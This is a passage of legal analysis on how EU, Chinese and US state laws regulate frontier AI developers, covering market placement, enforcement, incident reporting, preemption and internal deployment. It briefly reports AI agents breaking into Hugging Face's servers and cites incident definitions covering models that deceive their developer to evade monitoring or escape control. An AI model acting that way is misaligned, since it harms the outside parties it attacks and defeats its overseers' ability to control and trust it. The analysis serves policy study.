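A developer acting commercially places a model on the European market when it uploads the weights to a public repository from which Europeans can download them. The developer is the provider, so a repository host such as Hugging Face does not take on the duties of the companies that upload models to its site.

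US export rules generally do not cover published software, but the AI Act gives open-source developers a much narrower exemption. They need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the Union need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. None of these exemptions applies to models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes a frontier model does not benefit from them.

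Many "open" licences would not qualify as open source. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the Commission rejects licences that limit use to research or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 4, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, would not qualify on this reading.

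### A model inside another company's product

Suppose a Californian developer's model ends up in an app that writes medical notes for Spanish hospitals. The European Commission identifies the model's provider as follows.

| How the model reached Spain | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| The developer sells the app itself | The developer |
| The developer supplied the model to a software company in the Union, which sells the app | The developer |
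| The developer supplied it to a software company in Canada, which later sells the app in Spain | The developer |
| The same, but the developer had clearly ruled out distribution and use in the Union | The software company |

In each case the software company may have separate duties as provider of the app.

The Canadian cases are the doubtful ones. In the third row, the developer acquires European duties through someone else's decision, perhaps without knowing it. It could object that it supplied the model for use in Canada, whereas the Act refers to supply for distribution or use on the Union market. The Commission's practical answer is that every general-purpose model in use in the Union should have a responsible provider, and that a developer that doesn't want to be one can say so in its contract.

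The fourth row fits the text even less well. A provider develops a model or has it developed, and the Canadian company did neither if it bought a finished product. The company may also be unable to document how the model was trained or to test it properly. The Court of Justice could well reject this part of the guidelines, although the model would then have no provider.

A company can also become a provider by substantially changing someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a change as substantial if the additional training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the model has systemic risk, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission accepts that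 few modifications currently come close to either threshold.

### Developers abroad, and blocking European users

The Act applies to providers wherever they are based. A developer outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market, unless the open-source exemption applies. An American or Chinese company therefore has the same main duties as Mistral in Paris, though the Commission may find it harder to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe.

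A developer that keeps its model off the Union market has no duties as its provider, however capable the model is. But a customer's product can bring the model onto that market unless the developer excludes distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including as part of other companies' products. Meta's Llama 4 licence made only a partial exclusion. It withheld the rights to the model's image-reading versions from people and companies based in the EU, but let Europeans use products that contained them. On the Commission's reading, Meta would still be the provider if a company from outside the EU sold such a product in Europe.

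Whether EU product law covers an online seller generally depends on whether the seller targets customers in the Union. A developer that refuses European addresses and payment cards is probably not placing its model on the EU market, even if someone in Belgium gets access by disguising her location as Toronto. A developer that bans Europeans in its terms of service but bills thousands of them has a much weaker case that it is outside the market. The Commission also treats some internal uses that affect Europeans as placing a model on the market, so blocking outside customers may not be enough to avoid EU rules.

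### The AI Office's powers

The Commission alone enforces the duties of general-purpose model providers, and its AI Office does the work. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before the first date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the new powers as significant. The Commission can now

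1. request documents and information from a provider,
2. evaluate a model itself,
3. require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and
4. impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The €15 million figure is the higher of the two only if turnover is below €500 million.

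The Commission can evaluate a model when the provider's documents are insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, detailed rules on access to models and the use of independent experts took effect on 10 August 2026. The rules also let a company see the Commission's file and respond to its preliminary findings before it is fined. Anthropic had no comparable opportunity before the US order of 12 June.

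The power to restrict a model affects customers in a similar way to that order, but it applies only to the Union market. It also works much better on model access than on published weights, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

The Act does not require approval before release, so a developer that has notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk can launch it without waiting for an answer. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Such a warning would be useful evidence against the developer, but the Commission would still need to show that the developer had failed to assess or reduce the risk, or had broken some other duty.

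Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer that refuses to sign is still subject to the Act and may face more questions, because the AI Office knows less about what that developer is doing.

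Whether the AI Office has enough staff is less certain. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise these models by 2030.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported Virkkunen's statement that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

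The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. According to Virkkunen, whose breakdown appears in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Earlier accounts had suggested that all of the companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

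In the safety requests, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, so the Act may still cover a company that is not on the list.

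The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". In other parts of EU law, a company need not answer a simple request, though it can face a fine for a misleading answer. Mondaq explains that the same rule applies to requests about certain AI systems. But for general-purpose models, Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company.

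The Commission's power is narrower than the FTC's in one respect. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission question the provider of the model concerned, while the FTC's power extends to outsiders such as METR. A developer that had never placed a model on the Union market could argue that it was not a provider. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell widely in Europe, so they could not argue this about the models they sell there.

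By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48 notes that a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

### China's test of service to the public

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Like the AI Act, the measures cover foreign suppliers, and Chinese regulators can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

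For example, a developer might charge a chemical company €2 million to install a general-purpose model on the company's own servers, where only its engineers will use it to draft technical reports. If the customer is in Ludwigshafen and this is the model's first supply in the Union, the developer places the model on the market that day. China's 2023 measures on generative AI would not apply to the same sale in Nanjing, because the engineers are not the public, though China's data and cybersecurity laws still may. The measures would apply if the company later used the model to run a chatbot on its public website.

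The AI Act covers an online service open to any business but not to private individuals, whether or not business customers count as "the public". It is less clear how the Chinese measures treat such a service, because they don't define "the public".

The tests can also give the opposite results. If a university with no business purpose opens a free chatbot to everyone in Nanjing, the Chinese measures apply because the public can use the chatbot. If it does the same in Ludwigshafen, the university could argue that it never placed the model on the market because it was not acting in the course of a commercial activity.

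## Developers and deployment in US state laws

California law imposes some duties on developers because of the kind of company they are. These duties may begin the day a developer starts training a model, even if it never puts the model on the market. Other duties begin when the developer supplies the model to someone outside the company.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047. It requires publication and reporting instead of imposing a duty of reasonable care. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. New York and Illinois have since copied most of the California law's wording in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

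The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed them in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not include this ban.

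The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by 52 votes to 5 in the senate and 110 to 0 in the house, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

All three laws use the same two thresholds. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material changes. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. In California and New York, a company qualifies if it intends to use that much computing power, so its duties can begin on the first day of a training run.

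A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and took in $4 billion last year is a large frontier developer in all three states and is subject to every duty in the statutes.

A start-up that trained an equally large model but had only $80 million in revenue is a frontier developer with far fewer duties. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory could raise $5 billion, spend most of it on training, sell nothing and stay in this category for years. It would leave the category if a company with large revenues controlled it, because the law combines their revenues.

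The laws are less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. Suppose a software company downloads the weights of a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and uses another 10^22 to adapt it to write medical notes. The result is probably still a frontier model, since the original training run counts toward the threshold. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the software company has used only a ten-thousandth of that amount.

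Illinois's definition omits those words. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, which gives the state a slightly better argument that computing power from the original training run counts toward the fine-tuner's total. That reading would make almost anyone who adjusts a large open model a frontier developer, and a court would probably reject it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York, though a fine-tuner does a little more than that.

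The definitions also leave a gap when two companies train a model in turn. If one company uses 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.3 × 10^26, but neither company has passed the threshold on its own. Under the California and New York laws, this would seem to be a frontier model with no frontier developer. Under the European Commission's one-third rule for modified models, the second company would become the provider.

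### What it means to deploy a model

A developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A chatbot subscription, a private licence of the weights and a public download all meet this definition, regardless of how many customers there are or whether they pay.

The state laws can apply to a developer that isn't acting commercially, whereas the EU's AI Act requires commercial activity. In California, a university that trained a frontier model and gave it away would have to publish a report. New York exempts accredited colleges in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research. A cloud company that hosts someone else's model also makes it available, but the laws impose these duties only on developers.

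Under SB 53, giving an outsider access to a model is not deployment if the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer can therefore let METR test a new model, or let a contractor help train it, before publishing anything. The exclusion depends on what the outsider mainly does with the model. A bank that uses early access to repair its own software is using the model rather than developing or evaluating it, even if it also sends the developer comments. For the same reason, Anthropic probably deployed Mythos 5 when it supplied the model to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

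Illinois adds "researching" to the excluded purposes. The exclusion would cover a professor who studies how the model reasons, but not a drug company that uses the model to look for antibiotics, because the company is researching drugs rather than the model.

### What developers must publish and report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A small developer's report contains little more than the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

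"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. The developer's model must be likely to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The definition does not cover a customer who directs a model to steal patients' records from a chain of dental clinics, because a human is directing the attack and the harm is far too small. The patients would still have to rely on consumer-protection law.

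A large developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics, including how it assesses dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy or to use extensively inside the company. California does not set a level of danger at which the developer must stop, but a developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can still promise rather little, but it must address every topic, whereas under the FTC Act a company can avoid liability by promising nothing.

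The state laws forbid a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk to anyone, including investors and officials, whereas the FTC has to show that a statement was likely to mislead consumers. Unlike the FTC's ban, the state laws excuse false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The states differ more on deadlines, filings and audits.

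| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement that large developers must file | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual outside audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

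In all three states, a developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In New York, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and the people to contact. The Act does not let the state refuse a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous, as it might refuse a licence. A late filer owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its share of the regulator's costs, which is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois has the same daily penalty.

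New York can add to developers' duties without new legislation. The RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and lets that office write rules, which may include further reporting and publication requirements.

### Who enforces the duties

In all three states, only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only against a large frontier developer. The start-up with $80 million in revenue therefore violates SB 53 if it publishes no transparency report, but the law provides no penalty for it. Prosecutors might be able to sue the start-up under California's unfair competition law, which covers almost any unlawful business practice. The start-up would argue that the legislature chose to penalise only large firms.

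Employees can enforce some duties themselves. SB 53 forbids frontier developers of any size from retaliating against an employee responsible for safety who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation. The employee can ask a court for an injunction and recover legal fees. The amended RAISE Act has no equivalent provision.

None of these laws lets an official stop a release because the model is too dangerous, although campaigners have proposed giving California's courts such a power. These laws also leave other laws in place, so the attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October could rely on ordinary consumer-protection statutes.

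### Risks from internal use

SB 53 covers some models that nobody outside the company can use. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change.

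A developer that has trained a large model and has large revenues must file this report even if it does not release its best model. A laboratory with little revenue does not have to file it, however dangerous its model is.

The duty also depends on what the developer chooses to assess, because the developer must summarise only the assessments it makes, and its own framework determines whether it must make any. If the framework provides for one assessment a year, three of the four quarterly reports may be empty. The office cannot order the developer to stop using a model, which is part of a wider gap in oversight of internal use.

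Developers must report "critical safety incidents" whether or not they have deployed the model, but the definition is demanding. It covers

1. theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury,
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about,
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and
4. a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

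If an agent breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July, the incident would normally be covered only by the last item. The state would need to show that the agent deceived its developer as well as attacking an outsider. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

### Outside auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the framework and reporting rules. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, whereas the companies that signed the White House Accord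 in September agreed to outside assessments voluntarily.

California has instead begun to regulate the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two such bills on 9 September 2026, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models and systems. A California State Senate press release describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither bill adds an audit duty to SB 53, but a developer that needs an auditor for Illinois might well look for one in California's registry.

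### The link to the state

The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". A model trained in San Francisco that New Yorkers use is deployed partly in New York, so its developer has to comply even if it has no office there. The Act would not apply if the developer refused New York customers and kept all its work outside the state.

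SB 53 has no clause defining where it applies. California's courts presume that the legislature intends its statutes to apply only within the state, but this does little to help OpenAI or Anthropic because both have their headquarters there. A developer in Texas would have a stronger argument that the law does not apply to it, but only if it also stayed out of the California market.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because frontier developers deploy their models in all of them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the result a patchwork. The definitions support the first description, and the table of deadlines supports the second. But the differences add requirements without conflicting, so a developer that reports every incident within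 72 hours, files in both states that require it and has an annual audit can satisfy all three laws.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

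*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made it considerably harder to use the dormant Commerce Clause against laws like SB 53. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, or from their offspring. Nearly all of the state's pork came from elsewhere, so the ban in effect set rules for farms in states such as Iowa. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule.

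The producers also argued that the law's burden on trade clearly exceeded its local benefits, which is the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). They lost 5–4, and the five justices in the majority did not agree on why. Some thought that judges cannot weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty, and some thought the producers had not alleged a substantial enough burden. Six justices preserved the balancing test, so a developer could still use it.

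A developer would struggle to show discrimination, since California's law applies to the leading Californian companies and Illinois has no frontier developer of its own to favour. The burden also looks modest, because the laws mainly require documents, reports and, in Illinois, an audit, from companies that already publish similar material. Protecting the state's residents from disasters that could kill dozens of people is also a benefit that a judge can recognise more easily than a moral objection to how farmers treat pigs.

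The objection to New York's law is stronger in one respect than the objection to the pork law, which left an Iowa farmer free to raise pigs as he liked for sale in Ohio. A developer cannot keep a separate framework for New York, so once it sells there, the RAISE Act also governs how it assesses the use of its models inside an office in San Francisco. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished the pork law from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions with no connection to the state. New York would reply that the developer chose to sell to New Yorkers, and that a model that escaped control in San Francisco could harm them. That reply is probably enough to defend duties to publish and report, but it would be weaker if New York tried to forbid the internal use itself.

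Developers could also argue that the states are compelling them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that a California law requiring social media companies to report how they define hate speech and other disputed categories probably violated the First Amendment. A summary of safety tests is more factual than an opinion on hate speech, but a developer may well dispute what the state counts as a catastrophic risk.

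### Federal preemption

Valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and an agency can do so by regulation if Congress has authorized it. A president cannot do so merely by announcing a policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws since December 2025 were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement.

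In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, for instance as unconstitutional restraints on interstate commerce. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding from a federal broadband programme. Losing the money may persuade a state to repeal its law, but the law stays in force until the state repeals it or a court strikes it down.

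In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on the policy statement about chatbots' accuracy. In the statement, the FTC also claimed that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority. A policy statement lacks the force of law, so the FTC would have to persuade a court that the FTC Act itself conflicts with the state's rule. The FTC might be able to argue this about a state law that made a developer distort its model's answers. The same argument would be very hard to make about SB 53, because a developer can publish an honest safety report without deceiving anyone.

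The courts have not settled the matter. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 Act, but before any judge ruled, the state replaced the Act in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices.

All three frontier laws defer to federal rules to some extent. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and the state may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of its own. The federal rule can be nonbinding guidance, but a developer that chooses to follow it and then fails to comply violates California law. Illinois will defer only to a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

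Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a narrower draft from two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. They introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. How many of those laws' provisions would survive depends partly on whether "new" means later than the federal Act or additional to the obligations in it.

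Trahan changed course after the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but preserve more protective ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him.

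### One national standard or several state laws

The Trump administration argues that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies, especially start-ups, and that some states are regulating conduct beyond their borders. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 passed. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes the group's head, Matt Schruers, asking whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not".

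The concern about small firms has some merit for the hundreds of state bills on chatbots, hiring and health care, but little for the frontier laws. Those laws apply only to companies that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and their heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. The concern about differences between state laws is stronger. If ten more states copy SB 53 and each changes the deadline for reporting incidents or the audit rules, complying with all of them will become considerably harder.

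State officials mostly answer that Congress has not acted. Springfield Business Journal quotes Pritzker's complaint that many in Washington are "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who debated Schruers in December, argued that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Fiefia also objected to the FRONTIER Act's three-year preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

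But some of the states' own arguments favour federal control of catastrophic risk. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that in November the National Governors Association wanted the federal government to oversee national and international risks and the states to govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate. Fiefia would also leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are all about catastrophic risk, so under this division they are substitutes for a federal law that does not yet exist. Fiefia himself plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

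EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to adopt the strongest state protections as the national rule. Trahan's floor would partly achieve this, but a court or agency would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. A 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but a state law that required faster incident reports and no audits would be much harder to rank.

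## Internal use and testing, where nothing is sold

A developer can use a model for months before selling access to it, and may never sell access at all. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release. It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of frontier models, that in early 2026 developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. A rule that applies only after a sale does not cover this period, even if the model is already writing most of the company's code.

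### Four kinds of internal activity

Developers do at least four different things with models that outsiders cannot use.

1. Research. A developer trains a small model to deceive people, for example, to find out whether later safety training removes the behaviour.
2. Pre-release testing. It measures how well a finished model attacks a simulated network before deciding whether to launch it.
3. Operational internal use. Its employees use an unreleased model to write software or review contracts.
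4. Internal use that supports a product. It uses an unreleased model to decide which posts the users of its social network see.

A model can move from testing to routine internal use without anyone formally deciding that it should. Five researchers might try out a coding agent in March, and by September the whole engineering department might depend on it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as the stage when a system does useful work only inside the organisation that made it. They accept that this stage is hard to separate from development, because employees who use a system for their work often also produce the data that improves it.

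Internal versions of a model can be more dangerous than the ones customers get. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let an internal agent change experimental code or start training runs. But the users are employees the company can monitor, so some of the safeguards a public chatbot needs against anonymous criminals matter less.

### Three gaps in rules that begin at market entry

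Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from September 2025. They found three gaps in how these rules treat internal use.

First, it is unclear how far the laws cover internal use. The federal bill would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a government evaluation programme and would forbid them to deploy a system if they didn't comply. But it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban wouldn't apply to a model that stays inside the company. The two state laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of employees,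 the length of time or how much the company relies on the results.

The second gap is that developers often have to show compliance at one moment, while internal systems keep changing. A company that sells a model has reasons to keep each version stable, since its customers build software around it, but these reasons don't apply to an internal agent. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day in February and connects to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change was large enough to require disclosure under the company's own criteria. The EU's code of practice handles this better than a fixed date would. It calls for an updated report when a model gains new tools or more computing power to run on, though the developer still decides which changes are material.

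The third gap is missing information. Customers, journalists and competitors soon learn what a model can do once a company sells it, but nobody outside the company can learn this about an internal model. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because regulators need to know a model's size, abilities and uses to establish jurisdiction, but can't demand this information until they have jurisdiction.

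This circularity is less of a problem in the United States, where courts have enforced agencies' subpoenas before anyone decided whether the statute covered the company, as they did with the shoe manufacturer in *Endicott Johnson*. The agency must still know whom to ask, which is easy with companies as famous as OpenAI, and what to ask for, which is much harder. New York's register of developers will not list their internal models, and SB 53's quarterly reports on internal use contain only summaries of the developer's own assessments.

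European regulators have a similar problem. Under the code of practice, a developer submits a detailed model report when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, the AI Office would mainly see the company's general description of its safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents. Employees may supply some of the missing information. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission has launched a tool for whistleblowers and was adding 38 people to the AI Office.

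### How internal use could come under the AI Act

The AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers internal deployment. In a May 2026 analysis, Pistillo calls the question open but argues that the Act covers much of what developers do with unreleased models. His analysis follows an earlier memorandum on the same subject, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025).

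His argument is strongest for AI systems, meaning models combined with other software. The Act applies to a company that puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A Californian developer that lets its Dublin staff use an internal coding agent fits that definition quite well. The Act also applies to organisations in the Union that use AI systems, and to companies outside it if people in the Union use a system's output. If the agent ran only in San Francisco but the Dublin office used its research results, the Act could still apply.

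This has little effect by itself, because the Act's duties for systems depend mainly on what a system is for, and writing code is not a use the Act classes as high-risk. The duties that matter here, such as testing for large-scale dangers and reporting serious incidents, fall on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A developer becomes a model's provider only by placing the model on the market, and the Act has no equivalent of "own use" for models.

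Pistillo offers two ways around this. The first is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The term requires supply for use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity", and the EU's deforestation regulation defines that phrase to include use in a trader's own business. If the phrase means the same in the AI Act, a developer could place a model on the market by supplying it to its own staff. Pistillo concedes that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and removes most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

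He prefers the other argument, which relies on Recital 97. Under that recital, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". An agent that can run code and search files is a model built into a system. On this view, the developer in the example placed its model on the market when the Dublin staff began using the agent, and took on all the duties of a provider that day. Kwon and Casper read the recital the same way.

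The main difficulty is another sentence in Recital 97. Under it, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to supplying its customers, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence only in a footnote, but it is the best textual support a developer has for avoiding those duties. It seems to exclude the agent that writes code for the Dublin office, even though the agent is part of a system in service.

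According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines also apply the sentence in reverse, to developers' disadvantage. They treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that chooses what European users see on a social network probably qualifies on the first ground. One that sorts job applications in Dublin probably qualifies on the second, even if the company never offers it to anyone else.

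The coding agent could be judged essential or inessential. Kwon and Casper report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. A developer that relies on an unreleased model for most of the software in its products would struggle to argue that the model is inessential. It could respond that its engineers could have used an older model, or written the code themselves more slowly. The same dispute would arise over using a model to design its successor, the internal use that most worries safety researchers.

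A court might also give the recital little weight. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them. If the Court set Recital 97 aside, Pistillo would lose his best argument for covering models. The developer would lose the sentence on internal processes but would hardly need it, because in ordinary language a model that nobody outside the company can use is not on the market.

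Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the duties for general-purpose models did not cover internal use, the Act would still cover a specialised internal system that screens job applicants, but its model duties would not apply to the most capable models used only inside the company. That would be an odd result for a law concerned with systemic risk. But the EU's legislators may have intended it, since they included "own use" in the definition for systems and left it out for models.

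### The research exemptions

Two exemptions limit all these arguments. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of" scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service.

Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly because of the words "specifically" and "sole". A general-purpose model that both helps with research and drafts contracts has more than one purpose. Recital 25 supports his reading because it keeps any other AI system used for research subject to the Act. The recital also contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which gets only the temporary exemption in Article 2(8).

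A developer could point to the broader wording of Recital 109, which says that people who "develop or use" models for scientific research need not comply with the duties for general-purpose models, so using an ordinary model for science might be enough to qualify for the exemption. Pistillo answers that a recital cannot widen the exemption in the article, which also requires the developer to have built the model for scientific research.

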